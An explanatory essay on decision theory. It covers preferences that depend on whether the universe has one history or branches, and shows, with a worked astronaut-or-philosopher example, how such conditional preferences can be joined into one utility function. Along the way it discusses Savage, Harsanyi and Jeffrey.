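# Preferences that depend on which physical theory is true, and how to write them as one utility function

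## What does it mean to want something only if a physical theory is true?

A conditional preference is a ranking of outcomes that an agent holds on the supposition that something is true. The condition is usually ordinary, such as the weather or the result of an election, but it can also be a physical theory. For example, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches in which different things happen. A person who believes this might have different preferences about her future than a person who believes that only one future will happen. Someone who is undecided about the physics can hold both sets of preferences, each conditional on one of the theories.

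Decision theory studies how beliefs and wants combine into reasonable choices, and it normally describes an agent with a single set of values. Someone whose preferences depend on which physical theory is true can seem to have two sets. To examine whether the two fit together, we first need a few standard concepts, a little physics, and a clear account of what a person means by "I want this if that theory is true".

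### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as drawing a red card from a shuffled pack has credence 0.5 in rain. Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, distinguishes utility from pleasure and welfare. For example, a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades gives that outcome a higher utility than letting them die, although it is bad for her.

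The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. If a job has utility 1 and unemployment 0, and an applicant has credence 0.3 that she will get the job, then applying has expected utility 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

It is not obvious that a person's wants should fit on a numerical scale at all. The usual justification comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published a proof in 1947. They considered preferences among lotteries, a lottery being an arrangement that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and they assumed four axioms:

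- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered tea or coffee, she can rank them or call it a tie.
- Transitivity: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: given that same ranking, some lottery between tea and water is exactly as good to her as coffee for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

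According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences obey all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The proof builds this function by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. If the drinker is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of water, coffee has utility 0.7, even if she doesn't think in numbers.

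The function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing any preference. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different readings that agree on what is warmer than what. The drinker's utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 could just as well be 10, 24 and 30, because coffee would still lie seven tenths of the way from water to tea. Tea's utility is three times water's on the new scale, but that ratio has no meaning for her preferences. Two utility functions constructed separately each have their own zero and unit, so a 1 on one scale and a 1 on the other need not stand for equally good things. Economists know this problem from comparing two people, and it also arises for one person who has a separate function for each of two physical theories.

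The last concept is the sure-thing principle, from the statistician L. J. Savage. If two acts have the same result in some case, that result should not affect the choice between them. A house owner comparing two insurance policies that pay the same after a flood can ignore floods and compare the policies on everything else. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that the principle applies only if the choice does not change how likely the case is. Someone deciding whether to buy a house on higher ground cannot ignore floods, because the choice changes how likely the house is to flood. Physical theories meet this condition, since choosing a career or an insurance policy does not affect which theory of the universe is true.

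### One history or many branches

Quantum mechanics assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of observing a result is the square of its amplitude's size, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Physicists agree that this rule works. They disagree about what happens during a measurement, because the theory's basic equation, when also applied to the measuring device and the observer, leads to a state that contains all the possible results and never selects one.

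One-history physics is any theory on which a measurement has one actual outcome. It includes classical physics, collapse theories and Bohmian mechanics. Collapse theories add to quantum mechanics a process by which the state jumps to a single result. Bohmian mechanics adds particles that always have definite positions, and these positions determine what the measuring device shows. Branching physics, also known as the many-worlds reading, goes back to Hugh Everett in the 1950s and adds nothing to quantum mechanics. On this view, every physically possible result occurs on its own branch of the universe, where a copy of the observer sees it. Schwarz (2009) explains in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* that what others call the chance of a result is, on this view, the weight of a branch. A result with amplitude 0.6 is certain to happen, on a branch with Born weight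 0.6² = 0.36. The weight is a property of the branch and does not come from counting branches.

Experiments refuted classical physics as a fundamental theory about a century ago; under its laws, an atom's electrons would radiate away their energy and spiral into the nucleus almost at once. A preference about how things should go in a classical universe is therefore hypothetical, because it concerns a world unlike ours. Whether the universe has one history or branches is still disputed. Bohmian mechanics and the Everett reading agree on the results of ordinary quantum experiments, and although collapse theories predict small deviations, experiments have so far excluded only some versions of them. A person could have credence 0.4 or 0.1 in branching without making a scientific mistake. Her preferences for a branching universe and for a non-branching one may then both bear on what she ought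 to do now.

### The astronaut and the philosopher

In one example, a person would rather be an astronaut than a philosopher, but would most like to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another. The example comes from a reader's comment on Schwarz's 2009 post. The reader, who signed as Alastair, credited it to the philosopher Adam Elga, who had used it some years earlier in a seminar talk at Oxford that Alastair believed was still unpublished.

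Suppose that she can become an astronaut, become a philosopher, or let a quantum coin decide. The coin is a measurement with two results of equal Born weight, one leading to each career. The following utilities fit her preferences:

| Option | One history | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 1 | 1 |
| Philosopher | 0 | 0 |
| Quantum coin | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the branching column, "astronaut" means that she becomes an astronaut on every branch, and likewise for "philosopher".

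The coin's value in the one-history column has to be 0.5 because, in a single history, the coin is a lottery that ends in one career or the other, with expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0. In the branching column, the coin leads with certainty to one universe in which both careers exist. That universe is a separate outcome, and the axioms alone don't limit how good she may find it. A value of 1.5 means she prefers it to both of the uniform arrangements.

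The number also has an exact meaning in terms of lotteries, but the uncertainty must concern something that is the same on every branch, such as a distant digit of π that she has not looked up. A quantum gamble cannot measure her utilities in a branching universe, because both results would occur. With the right kind of uncertainty, she is indifferent between being an astronaut everywhere and having a two-thirds chance of the mixture with a one-third chance of being a philosopher everywhere, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

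Some philosophers would reject the 1.5. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational agent in a branching universe must treat Born weights like probabilities, which would bring the coin's value back down to 0.5, and Alastair expected Wallace to dismiss the wish for a mixture as incoherent. Schwarz rejects their argument because it assumes too narrow a view of what people can care about. The example accepts the wish as stated, and the dispute over it depends on what rationality requires of an agent who expects to branch.

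A more general point in the same post by Schwarz explains why the two columns need not conflict. Suppose someone chooses 10 euros over 10 apples today, and 10 apples over 10 euros tomorrow. Many economic models would treat this as a change of preference. But she may always have preferred apples if she got money the day before, and money if she didn't. Her preferences would then be the same on both days, and the model's description of the outcomes would have left out what she received the day before. People value entire ways things might be. The would-be astronaut who wants the coin to decide under one theory but not under the other seems inconsistent only if "letting the coin decide" counts as one outcome. If the description of the outcome includes the physics, there are two outcomes, and she may rank them differently, which makes a single utility function for both theories possible.

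### Three readings of a conditional want

"I want A if theory T is true" has at least three meanings, and they lead to different utilities.

Often a person wants A only as a means to something else. A security officer at a bank may want to buy quantum encryption equipment if quantum mechanics is correct, because only then will the equipment keep the bank's messages secret. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the similar example of a man who wants a hammer because he believes it will help him hang a picture. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is that the utility of A is the average of its utility with T true and its utility with T false, weighted by the credence in each given A. If secrecy has utility 1 and exposure 0, and the officer has credence 0.9 that the physics is right, the equipment has utility 0.9. If her credence falls to 0.5, so does the utility, although she still cares about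 the same thing. Under every theory, she ranks complete outcomes in which the secrets are kept above those in which they leak. The astronaut's want would be of this kind if she favoured the coin only because it secured something else that she values equally in a single history. But in Elga's example, she is meant to like the mixture for its own sake.

The agent might instead want a conditional statement, "if T then A", to be true. In logic, such a statement counts as true whenever its if-part is false. Someone who only wanted "if the universe branches, I have both careers" to be true would therefore get what she wanted if the universe did not branch, even if she spent her one life in a job she hated. This would give her a reason to hope that the universe has only one history, but nothing in the example suggests that she hopes for this.

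In *Conditional desires*, the linguist Kai von Fintel uses a football example to show that the same reading fails in everyday speech. A fan wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League, and if they don't, he wants Barcelona to win. Dortmund wins in all the outcomes he likes best, so "if Dortmund does not win, Barcelona does" is true in all of them. But so is "if Dortmund does not win, Real Madrid does". If he only wanted the conditional to be true, he would therefore have no preference between Barcelona and Madrid, but he does. Reading the conditional as a claim about what would have happened otherwise doesn't help, since a fan who sees Dortmund win doesn't care who would have won in their place.

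The fan sets aside the outcomes in which Dortmund wins and ranks the rest. This is the remaining reading, on which the agent wants A on the supposition of T. Von Fintel expresses it as a restriction: among the situations that the agent considers possible and in which the condition holds, the best are those in which she gets A. The formula works well for one-history and branching physics as long as she gives each some credence. It fails for classical physics if she is certain that classical physics is false, because no situations are left to rank and every claim about what she wants if the universe is classical becomes trivially true. Making sense of those wants requires the supposition to include worlds that she can describe but no longer considers possible.

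The most developed philosophical account of this reading is by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, in "Desires" (2008). They hold that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition, whereas most philosophers had included only the object. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post on their article, gives the example of wanting to have an ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the craving passes and no ice cream arrives, the earlier desire has been neither satisfied nor thwarted. McDaniel and Bradley call such a desire cancelled and compare it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails.

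| | Wanting "if T then A" to be true | Wanting A on the supposition of T |
|---|---|---|
| T true, A happens | satisfied | satisfied |
| T true, A does not happen | frustrated | frustrated |
| T false | satisfied | cancelled |

An unsatisfied or outweighed desire is easily mistaken for a cancelled one. Someone who says that she wants tea if there is sugar probably wants tea with sugar, and is disappointed to find the sugar bowl empty. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that an ordinary desire, such as that Bob be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. *Desires with Presuppositions* argues that the desire for Bob's happiness would persist but be outweighed, and Bradley agreed in a reply below the post that this was the better description. The post also gives a test, which is whether the lack of the desired thing is in any way bad from the point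 of view of the person who desired it. The test distinguishes two women who both fit the astronaut example. One shrugs on hearing that there is a single history and gets on with her training. The other is crestfallen because she had been hoping to live both lives. Her desire for a branching universe containing both careers is unconditional, much like the desire for tea with sugar.

Ashley Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, doubts that philosophers need a category of cancelled desires. In one example, Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then either eats out of politeness or goes to bed. McDaniel and Bradley think it wrong to call his earlier desire satisfied if he eats or frustrated if he goes to bed. Shaw replies that "satisfied" can mean either that what was desired came true or that the desire ended in the normal way, as hunger ends by eating. Tom's polite meal satisfies his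 earlier desire only in the first sense, because the desire was gone before he ate. Distinguishing the two senses removes the puzzle that called for a third status. This is a good reply for appetites, but it hardly applies to the case of physics, where the condition is a fact about the universe and the person's want need not end. The astronaut who learns that there is one history can go on ranking branching universes as she always did.

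Decision theory needs only the ranking, so a conditional preference requires less than McDaniel and Bradley's conditional desire. A person stuck with a craving for chocolate may prefer craving it and eating it to craving it and going without, and still feel no desire for chocolate on the supposition that she craves it. Asked what more a desire requires, Bradley commented that it has to be "something 'warmer'", with a pull like that of an urge. This warmth doesn't affect which option ranks highest. A later comment on the post makes a more consequential proposal, that a person with a conditional desire would rather have it satisfied than cancelled. For the astronaut, this would mean preferring a branching universe with the mixture to a universe with one history. Her two columns don't imply that preference, because they rank outcomes only within each theory, and the 1.5 in one column is not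 yet comparable with the 1 in the other.

These preferences are easily confused with two similar kinds of attitude. Another of von Fintel's sentences, "If April lives in Bolivia, she wants to live in Bolivia", reports what April wants if she is there, not a want she has now about a supposed case. Similarly, a person who expects that coming to believe in branching would change her tastes is making a forecast about her psychology. The astronaut already has her preference for the mixture today, before she is convinced of anything. The condition can also concern likelihood. Lennertz (2021), in *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes*, asks what it is to intend to go to a baseball game if it is likely that a certain pitcher plays. Someone might similarly want the quantum coin if branching is likely. An agent who maximises expected utility needs no separate attitude for this, because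 her credence accounts for the likelihood and the condition of her preference can remain branching itself.

### Does every such want rest on one that ignores the facts?

If a person's preference for the coin depends on the universe branching, we can ask what explains the dependence. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen asked the corresponding question about moral principles in *Facts and principles* (2003). He argues that a principle that rests on a fact always presupposes a principle that does not. His argument has three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does. Second, that explanation involves a further principle, which a person could still hold even if she came to deny the fact. Third, the series of explanations comes to an end. So anyone with a principle based on facts is committed to some principle that holds whatever the facts are.

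Cohen's own example is promise-keeping. Suppose that people should keep their promises because others can pursue their projects only if promises are kept. This fact about projects supports the principle only for someone who also thinks that people should be helped to pursue their projects, and that further principle would still hold if broken promises turned out to do no harm. It may itself rest on another fact, such as that people can be happy only when they have projects. In that case it also depends on a principle about happiness, and so on until we reach a principle that rests on no fact. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, summarizes Cohen as arguing that some of a person's principles must hold independently of how the world happens to be.

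Critics have attacked more than one step of this argument. Ypi argues in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man* that the search for fact-free principles leads to an infinite regress, of the kind Plato raised against his own theory of Forms. If something further must always explain why a principle applies to a set of facts, then that explanation needs its own explanation. *How Insensitive* objects that a fact-free principle can be trivial. From any principle P that rests on a fact F, one can construct the statement "if F, then P", which does not depend on F. But this statement only repeats that F supports P, so it cannot explain why. The explanation has to come from a more general principle, or from showing what is valuable about the thing in light of the facts.

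The astronaut's preferences show where this objection applies. She wants the coin because she believes the universe branches. That want follows from her belief together with her full table of preferences, which ranks the coin first if the universe branches and astronaut first if it does not. She can keep the table whatever physicists discover. In a sense, then, Cohen's conclusion carries over directly to preferences, since any collection of theory-dependent wants can be restated as a ranking of worlds, with the theory included in the description of each world. *How Insensitive* calls this restatement trivial, but it is all a utility function requires, because the function only has to represent what an agent prefers, without explaining it.

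Cohen's stronger claim, that a deeper commitment explains the dependence, is much less secure for wants than for principles. The astronaut may want as many kinds of life as possible to be lived by someone who is her, and want the exciting one when only one can be. Or she may simply like a mixture across branches, as some people like salt on melon, and have no further explanation. Someone who puts forward a principle as binding can be asked why the fact should matter, but someone with a taste need not have an answer. *Cohen to the Rescue!* (Pogge 2008) distinguishes facts mentioned inside a principle from facts on which the principle's application depends. If the astronaut's preference is a brute taste, its fact seems to be of the first kind, because branching is part of what she likes, not a reason for liking it. Cohen's first premise concerns facts that lend support, so it would not apply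 to her preference.

Whether she has a deeper want makes a practical difference when she encounters a theory she hasn't considered. Suppose a cosmologist persuades her that space is infinite and contains, very far away, other people exactly like her, all within a single unbranching history. If she wants many kinds of life to be lived by someone who is her, she can ask whether those distant duplicates count as her, and she may extend her preferences accordingly. If she has only a table with two columns, it has no entry for this universe, and she will have to decide afresh.

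## How are such preferences written as one utility function?

The would-be astronaut has one column of utilities for a single history and another for a branching universe, and the two scales are not yet comparable. While she is unsure about the physics, she needs all the utilities on one scale to choose. She can convert them using only multiplication and addition, and the result agrees with every preference she already has.

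### Joining the columns

The construction has four steps:

1. Sort all worlds by the theory that is true in them. A world is a complete way things might be, physics included, so each world falls into exactly one group, provided that the theories exclude one another and leave no gaps. A group for "some other theory" can collect the remainder.
2. Take the agent's preferences among lotteries over the worlds in one group, T. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u_T represents them. Do the same for every group.
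3. For each theory, choose a positive number a_T, the scale factor, and any number b_T.
4. Give every world w in group T the utility U(w) = a_T × u_T(w) + b_T.

The astronaut's case has five worlds. In the one-history group, she is an astronaut in one world (utility 1) and a philosopher in the other (utility 0). The coin adds no third world to this group, because in a single history it leads to only one of the two careers. In the branching group, she is an astronaut on every branch of one world (1) and a philosopher on every branch of another (0), and the third world has the mixture (1.5). If we leave the one-history utilities unchanged and give the branching group a scale factor of 5 and a constant of −4, the three branching worlds have utilities 1, −4 and 3.5.

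Her preferences about a branching universe have not changed. The mixture is still best and philosophy everywhere is still worst. She is still indifferent between being an astronaut everywhere, which has utility 1, and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the mixture and a one-third chance of philosophy everywhere. The gamble's expected utility is 2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × (−4) = 1.

This works for any positive a_T and any b_T. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so for a lottery over worlds in group T, the expected value of U is a_T times the expected value of u_T, plus b_T. Since a_T is positive, whichever of two such lotteries has the higher expected u_T also has the higher expected U. If a_T were negative, the agent's preferences among these lotteries would be reversed, and if it were zero, she would be indifferent between them.

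So anyone whose preferences are coherent within each theory has a utility function covering all the theories, however much those preferences differ from one theory to another. Someone could love an outcome under branching physics and loathe the same outcome in a single history, and the construction would still work. No world has both branching physics and a single history, so the function never has to assign two utilities to one world.

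### Why the function must have this form

We can also show that this construction is the only way to join the columns. Suppose the agent also has overall preferences, which cover lotteries that mix worlds from different groups, such as an even chance of being an astronaut in a single history or a philosopher on every branch. Suppose that these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree with her conditional preferences about any lottery confined to a single group.

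By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, some function V on all the worlds represents her overall preferences. Now ignore every world outside group T. Among lotteries over the worlds that are left, V and u_T represent the same preferences. Two functions that do this can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so within the group V(w) = a_T × u_T(w) + b_T for some positive a_T and some b_T. The same argument applies to every other group, which means that V has exactly the form of U. (If the agent is indifferent among all the worlds in a group, u_T is constant and any positive a_T will do.)

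The proof also shows how to find a_T and b_T. In the branching column, philosophy everywhere has u_T = 0 and being an astronaut everywhere has u_T = 1. So b_T is the overall utility of the philosophy world, and a_T is the overall utility of the astronaut world minus b_T. Since the zero and unit of V are arbitrary, we can set the one-history scale factor to 1 and its constant to 0. We then only need to find the scale factor k and the constant b for branching physics.

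The proof's weak point is its assumption about mixed lotteries. Nobody can offer a person a lottery in which a throw of the dice determines whether the universe branches. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler used similar lotteries, over outcomes such as "$50, and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that preferences among these lotteries are not choices. Each lottery comes with its own probabilities for the state of the world, whereas a person can act only on the beliefs she has. She may still have a view about which lottery is better. If she has none, U still represents her conditional preferences, but those preferences do not determine k or b.

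### Theories in the place of people

The same mathematics appears in a result about societies that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that every member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the society's preferences do too, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the society also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

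Harsanyi's reasoning can be applied to physics by replacing citizens with theories. An act has some expected value of u_T under each theory, just as a policy gives each citizen some level of utility. If an agent is indifferent between any two acts that are equally good under every theory, Harsanyi's reasoning implies that she values acts by a weighted sum of these expected values. The weight on each theory combines her credence in it with its scale factor. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much one citizen's gain should count against another's loss, and nothing so far determines the scale factors either.

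A theorem about combining experts' rankings helps explain why every theory must have a positive weight. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, assume that if two separate groups of experts both rank x above y, the merged group does too, and that this still holds if one of the groups is indifferent. Provided that the experts' rankings are varied enough, each group's ranking must then come from a weighted average with positive weights. Without the assumption about indifference, some experts can outrank others, and a lower-ranked expert has no influence in a group that contains a higher-ranked one. An agent who treated theories this way might ignore everything that could happen in a single history as long as branching was still possible, which would contradict her preferences about single histories.

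In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's theorem, each expert also keeps the same weight in every group they join. Scale factors behave similarly. Suppose an agent gives some credence to collapse theories, Bohmian mechanics and branching, and an experiment then rules out Bohmian mechanics. Her credences in collapse theories and branching rise, but the ratio between the scale factors of those two stays the same, because she learned nothing from the experiment about what she wants.

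The comparison has limits because all the citizens exist and a policy affects each of them, while only one physical theory is true. A theory's weight therefore includes a credence, unlike a citizen's. Citizens can also disagree about the same outcome, which the society still has to rank. But only one theory is true in any given world, so the preferences for different theories conflict only when the agent has to choose an act without knowing which theory is true.

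### Choosing without knowing the physics

We can work out the expected utility of an act in two stages. First, suppose that T is true and average over the worlds the act might then lead to. This gives a_T × E_T(u_T) + b_T, where E_T(u_T) is the expected value of u_T for that act if T is true. Then average over the theories, weighting each by the agent's credence in it, c_T:

Expected utility = the sum over all theories T of c_T × (a_T × E_T(u_T) + b_T)

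For the astronaut, let c be her credence in branching physics, so that her credence in a single history is 1 − c, and leave the constant b at zero for now. If the universe branches, choosing the coin over being an astronaut improves her situation from k to 1.5k, a gain of 0.5k. If there is one history, it costs her 0.5. The coin is therefore the better choice exactly when c × 0.5k is greater than (1 − c) × 0.5, which simplifies to

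ck > 1 − c

Suppose she thinks branching fairly unlikely and has c = 0.2:

| Option | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 |
| Philosopher | 0 | 0 |
| Quantum coin | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.9 |

With k = 1 she should become an astronaut, and with k = 5 she should let the coin decide. Her best choice changes at k = 4, which equals the odds against branching, 0.8 to 0.2. Her two original columns don't determine whether k is above or below 4. Two people could therefore agree about the physics, have the same preferences under each theory, and still choose differently.

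A scale factor of 5 means that the difference between two arrangements, such as being an astronaut everywhere and being a philosopher everywhere, matters five times as much to her if the universe branches. It does not mean that she likes a branching universe five times as much as a single history. In the earlier calculation with k = 5 and b = −4, being an astronaut everywhere had a utility of 1, the same as being an astronaut in a single history, even though the stakes were five times as high under branching.

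### When the constants matter

Setting b to zero did not affect the astronaut's choice. With b = −4, each option in the k = 5 column loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the coin still beats being an astronaut by 0.1. In general, the constants add the sum of c_T × b_T to an act's expected utility. If the agent's credences are the same whichever act she chooses, this sum is the same for every act and does not affect how the acts rank.

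The constants do describe how she would feel about the physics itself. Of the two women who fit the example, one shrugs on hearing that there is only one history and the other is crestfallen. Suppose that both have k = 5 and would pick the best arrangement once they knew the truth. In a single history they would choose to be an astronaut, with utility 1, and in a branching universe they would choose the mixture, with utility 7.5 + b. A woman with b = −6.5 is indifferent between the two discoveries, while a woman with b = 0 badly wants the universe to branch. Yet at any given credence, both make the same choice among the three options.

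This changes if the choice is evidence about the physics. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she will perform. She therefore weights each physical theory by her credence in it given the act, as in Jeffrey's rule. For example, suppose the astronaut believes that people who feel drawn to the coin have often absorbed good arguments for branching and since forgotten them. Her credence in branching is 0.60 given that she chooses to be an astronaut, and 0.65 given that she chooses the coin. Let k = 1, and suppose she dreads living in a branching universe, so b = −10.

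- Astronaut: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (1 − 10) = −5.00
- Quantum coin: 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × (1.5 − 10) = −5.35

According to evidential decision theory, she should become an astronaut, because choosing the coin would be evidence that the universe branches, which she dreads. If she didn't care about branching as such, b would be zero, the two values would be 1 and 1.15, and the coin would have the higher value. Causal decision theorists reject this use of the constant because they think an agent should consider only what her act can bring about, and she can't make the universe branch by choosing a career. They would use the same credence in branching for both options. The coin then has the higher value whenever that credence is above one half, however much she dreads branching.

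The constants also matter if an act influences whether the condition holds. In an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, Baccelli describes an archer who will receive $100 if he misses a target. He can miss on purpose, so his decision depends partly on how much he minds missing. Economists call this moral hazard, and Baccelli (2019) analyses bets on events that the bettor can influence in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*. Nobody can influence which fundamental theory is true, so only the evidential case remains for preferences about physics.

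### Savage's states and consequences

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the most influential theory of choice under uncertainty, but the astronaut does not fit into it easily. Savage separates what an agent is uncertain about from what she cares about. A state is a way the world might be, independently of what she does. A consequence is what she ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage derives probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken them as given. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, she maximises expected utility relative to one set of probabilities for states and one set of utilities for consequences.

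In this representation, a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose that the states are the physical theories and that "a quantum coin decides her career" is a consequence. Its utility would have to be lower than that of being an astronaut to match her preference in a single history, but higher to match her preference if the universe branches. One of Savage's axioms rules out this reversal. If an agent prefers getting one consequence in every state to getting another in every state, she must also prefer the first given any event to which she gives nonzero probability. With c = 0.2 and k = 1, the astronaut prefers being an astronaut in every state to having the coin decide in every state, but she prefers the coin given branching.

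Baccelli compares this axiom to a rule that a society may prefer something only if all its members do. Harsanyi's theorem uses the converse condition, that a society prefers something if all its members do, which is much easier to accept.

The problem also arises outside physics. The economist Robert Aumann raised it in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. In Aumann's example, a man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. How much he values $100 may well depend on whether she survives. Baccelli, who calls the man Mr Smith, considers several ways he might react to her death. He might renounce the world and prefer less money to more, in which case her death reverses his ranking, as branching reverses the astronaut's.

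He might instead still want money after her death but become more cautious. Suppose *x* dollars have utility *x* if his wife lives and √*x* if she dies, and he gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that he can bet either on her death or on her recovering within a week, which he thinks has a probability of 0.1. If the prize is $100, the bet on a quick recovery is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death only 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. Savage infers which of two events a person thinks more likely from which one she would rather bet on, so he needs an axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect this choice. Mr Smith violates the axiom even though his beliefs are definite.

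The example of the cautious husband shows that ranking consequences in the same order in every state is not enough. As Baccelli explains, given the rest of Savage's axioms, the axiom about prizes requires the utility functions for different states to be positive affine transformations of one another. For preferences about physics, this would mean that the agent has essentially the same u_T under every theory. The astronaut's two columns, (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 1.5), don't meet this requirement, because no such transformation moves the coin from halfway between the two careers to a point above both.

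Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing the consequences. Mr Smith stands to receive either $100 with his wife alive or $100 with his wife dead, and these are different consequences, each with its own utility. Savage had already treated a similar case the same way in his book. A woman going on a picnic has to buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, and which purchase is better depends on where the picnic is. According to Savage, the consequence of buying the racquet is something like sitting on the beach with a new racquet while everyone else swims, not just owning a racquet.

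For the astronaut, the corresponding step is to include the physics in the consequence, as U does by assigning utilities to whole worlds. But Savage's theorem also assumes that for every consequence there is a constant act, meaning an act that leads to that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that Savage uses this assumption without listing it among his axioms. It causes trouble even in his own introductory example, in which a man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One consequence is a six-egg omelette, so there would have to be an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

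Once the consequences specify which physical theory is true, constant acts are impossible by definition. One such act would have to give the astronaut a career on each of several branches in a universe that has no branches. With three arrangements and two theories there are six consequences, and an act assigns one of them to each theory, which makes 36 acts. Only nine are possible, and none of the six constant acts is among them. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, finds the same pattern in a small business example, where only four of sixteen acts are coherent. Schipper also quotes a letter from Aumann on nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

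Baccelli also objects that redescription makes it impossible for anyone to violate the axioms that Mr Smith violated. Both objections are serious for Savage's project, because he wanted to derive a person's beliefs from her preferences among acts, which required a large stock of acts and axioms that rule something out. Schipper considers discarding the incoherent acts and concludes that too few remain to reveal what the agent believes. The construction of U is less ambitious, because it starts from an agent who already has credences and conditional preferences. Her conditional preferences concern only lotteries over worlds that are possible under the theory in question.

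Savage's approach can also work with fewer constant acts. Gaifman and Liu prove that two are enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences. They take one good and one bad constant act and find the utility of every other act by comparing it with bets between the two. For example, the astronaut could use her two careers as the constant acts. With c = 0.2 and k = 1, the act "coin if the universe branches, philosopher if it doesn't" is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the same as a bet that makes her an astronaut with probability 0.3 and a philosopher otherwise. However, the method gives the gap between the two careers the same size under both theories, which amounts to setting k = 1. If her k were really 5, the method would represent the difference as part of her beliefs.

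Another solution, from economics, is to let utility depend on the state. In a framework that Aumann developed with Frank Anscombe in 1963, an act assigns a lottery to each state. *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem inside each state yields a separate utility function for each one, just as the second step of the construction yields a u_T for each theory. To separate probability from utility, Anscombe and Aumann added an assumption that makes these functions agree. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this is a substantial loss of generality. Dreze and Rustichini's survey in the *Handbook of Utility Theory* describes how, without the assumption, the agent maximises the expected value of a state-dependent utility. Insurance economists routinely use such functions, since money can be worth more or less to a person who has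 fallen ill. U is also a state-dependent utility, with physical theories as the states.

### Jeffrey's single space

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey removed the division between states and consequences by assigning both credence and utility to propositions, which we can think of as sets of worlds. "The universe branches", "the coin decides my career" and "I receive $100" each have a credence and a utility. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* argues that this change matters little technically, since Savage's consequences can include anything an agent cares about. It warns that the word "consequence" encourages people to think only of simple events such as receiving money.

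For Mr Smith, "I receive $100" is true in some worlds where his wife lives and in some where she dies. Its utility is the average over both kinds of world, weighted by how likely he thinks each is if he receives the money. This calculation doesn't require the money to have a fixed value of its own, or an act that delivers $100 and a living wife whatever happens in the operation. The astronaut's case works the same way. With c = 0.2 and k = 5, the proposition that the coin decides has utility 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.9, as in the table.

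*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a proposition a concern if it is specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The astronaut has five concerns, one for each world in the construction. Jeffrey's averaging rule doesn't restrict the utilities of concerns, because no concern is made up of others, and an agent can combine any such utilities with any credences. So U is a permissible utility function in Jeffrey's framework for any scale factors and constants, and the averaging rule extends it from the five worlds to every other proposition.

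Jeffrey's rule weights theories evidentially, by the agent's credences given the act. But a causal decision theorist can use his framework too. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the framework for describing an agent's beliefs and utilities from the rule that picks the best act. Someone who thinks the astronaut's dread of branching should not affect her career can keep the same U on the same worlds and weight the theories by her unconditional credences.

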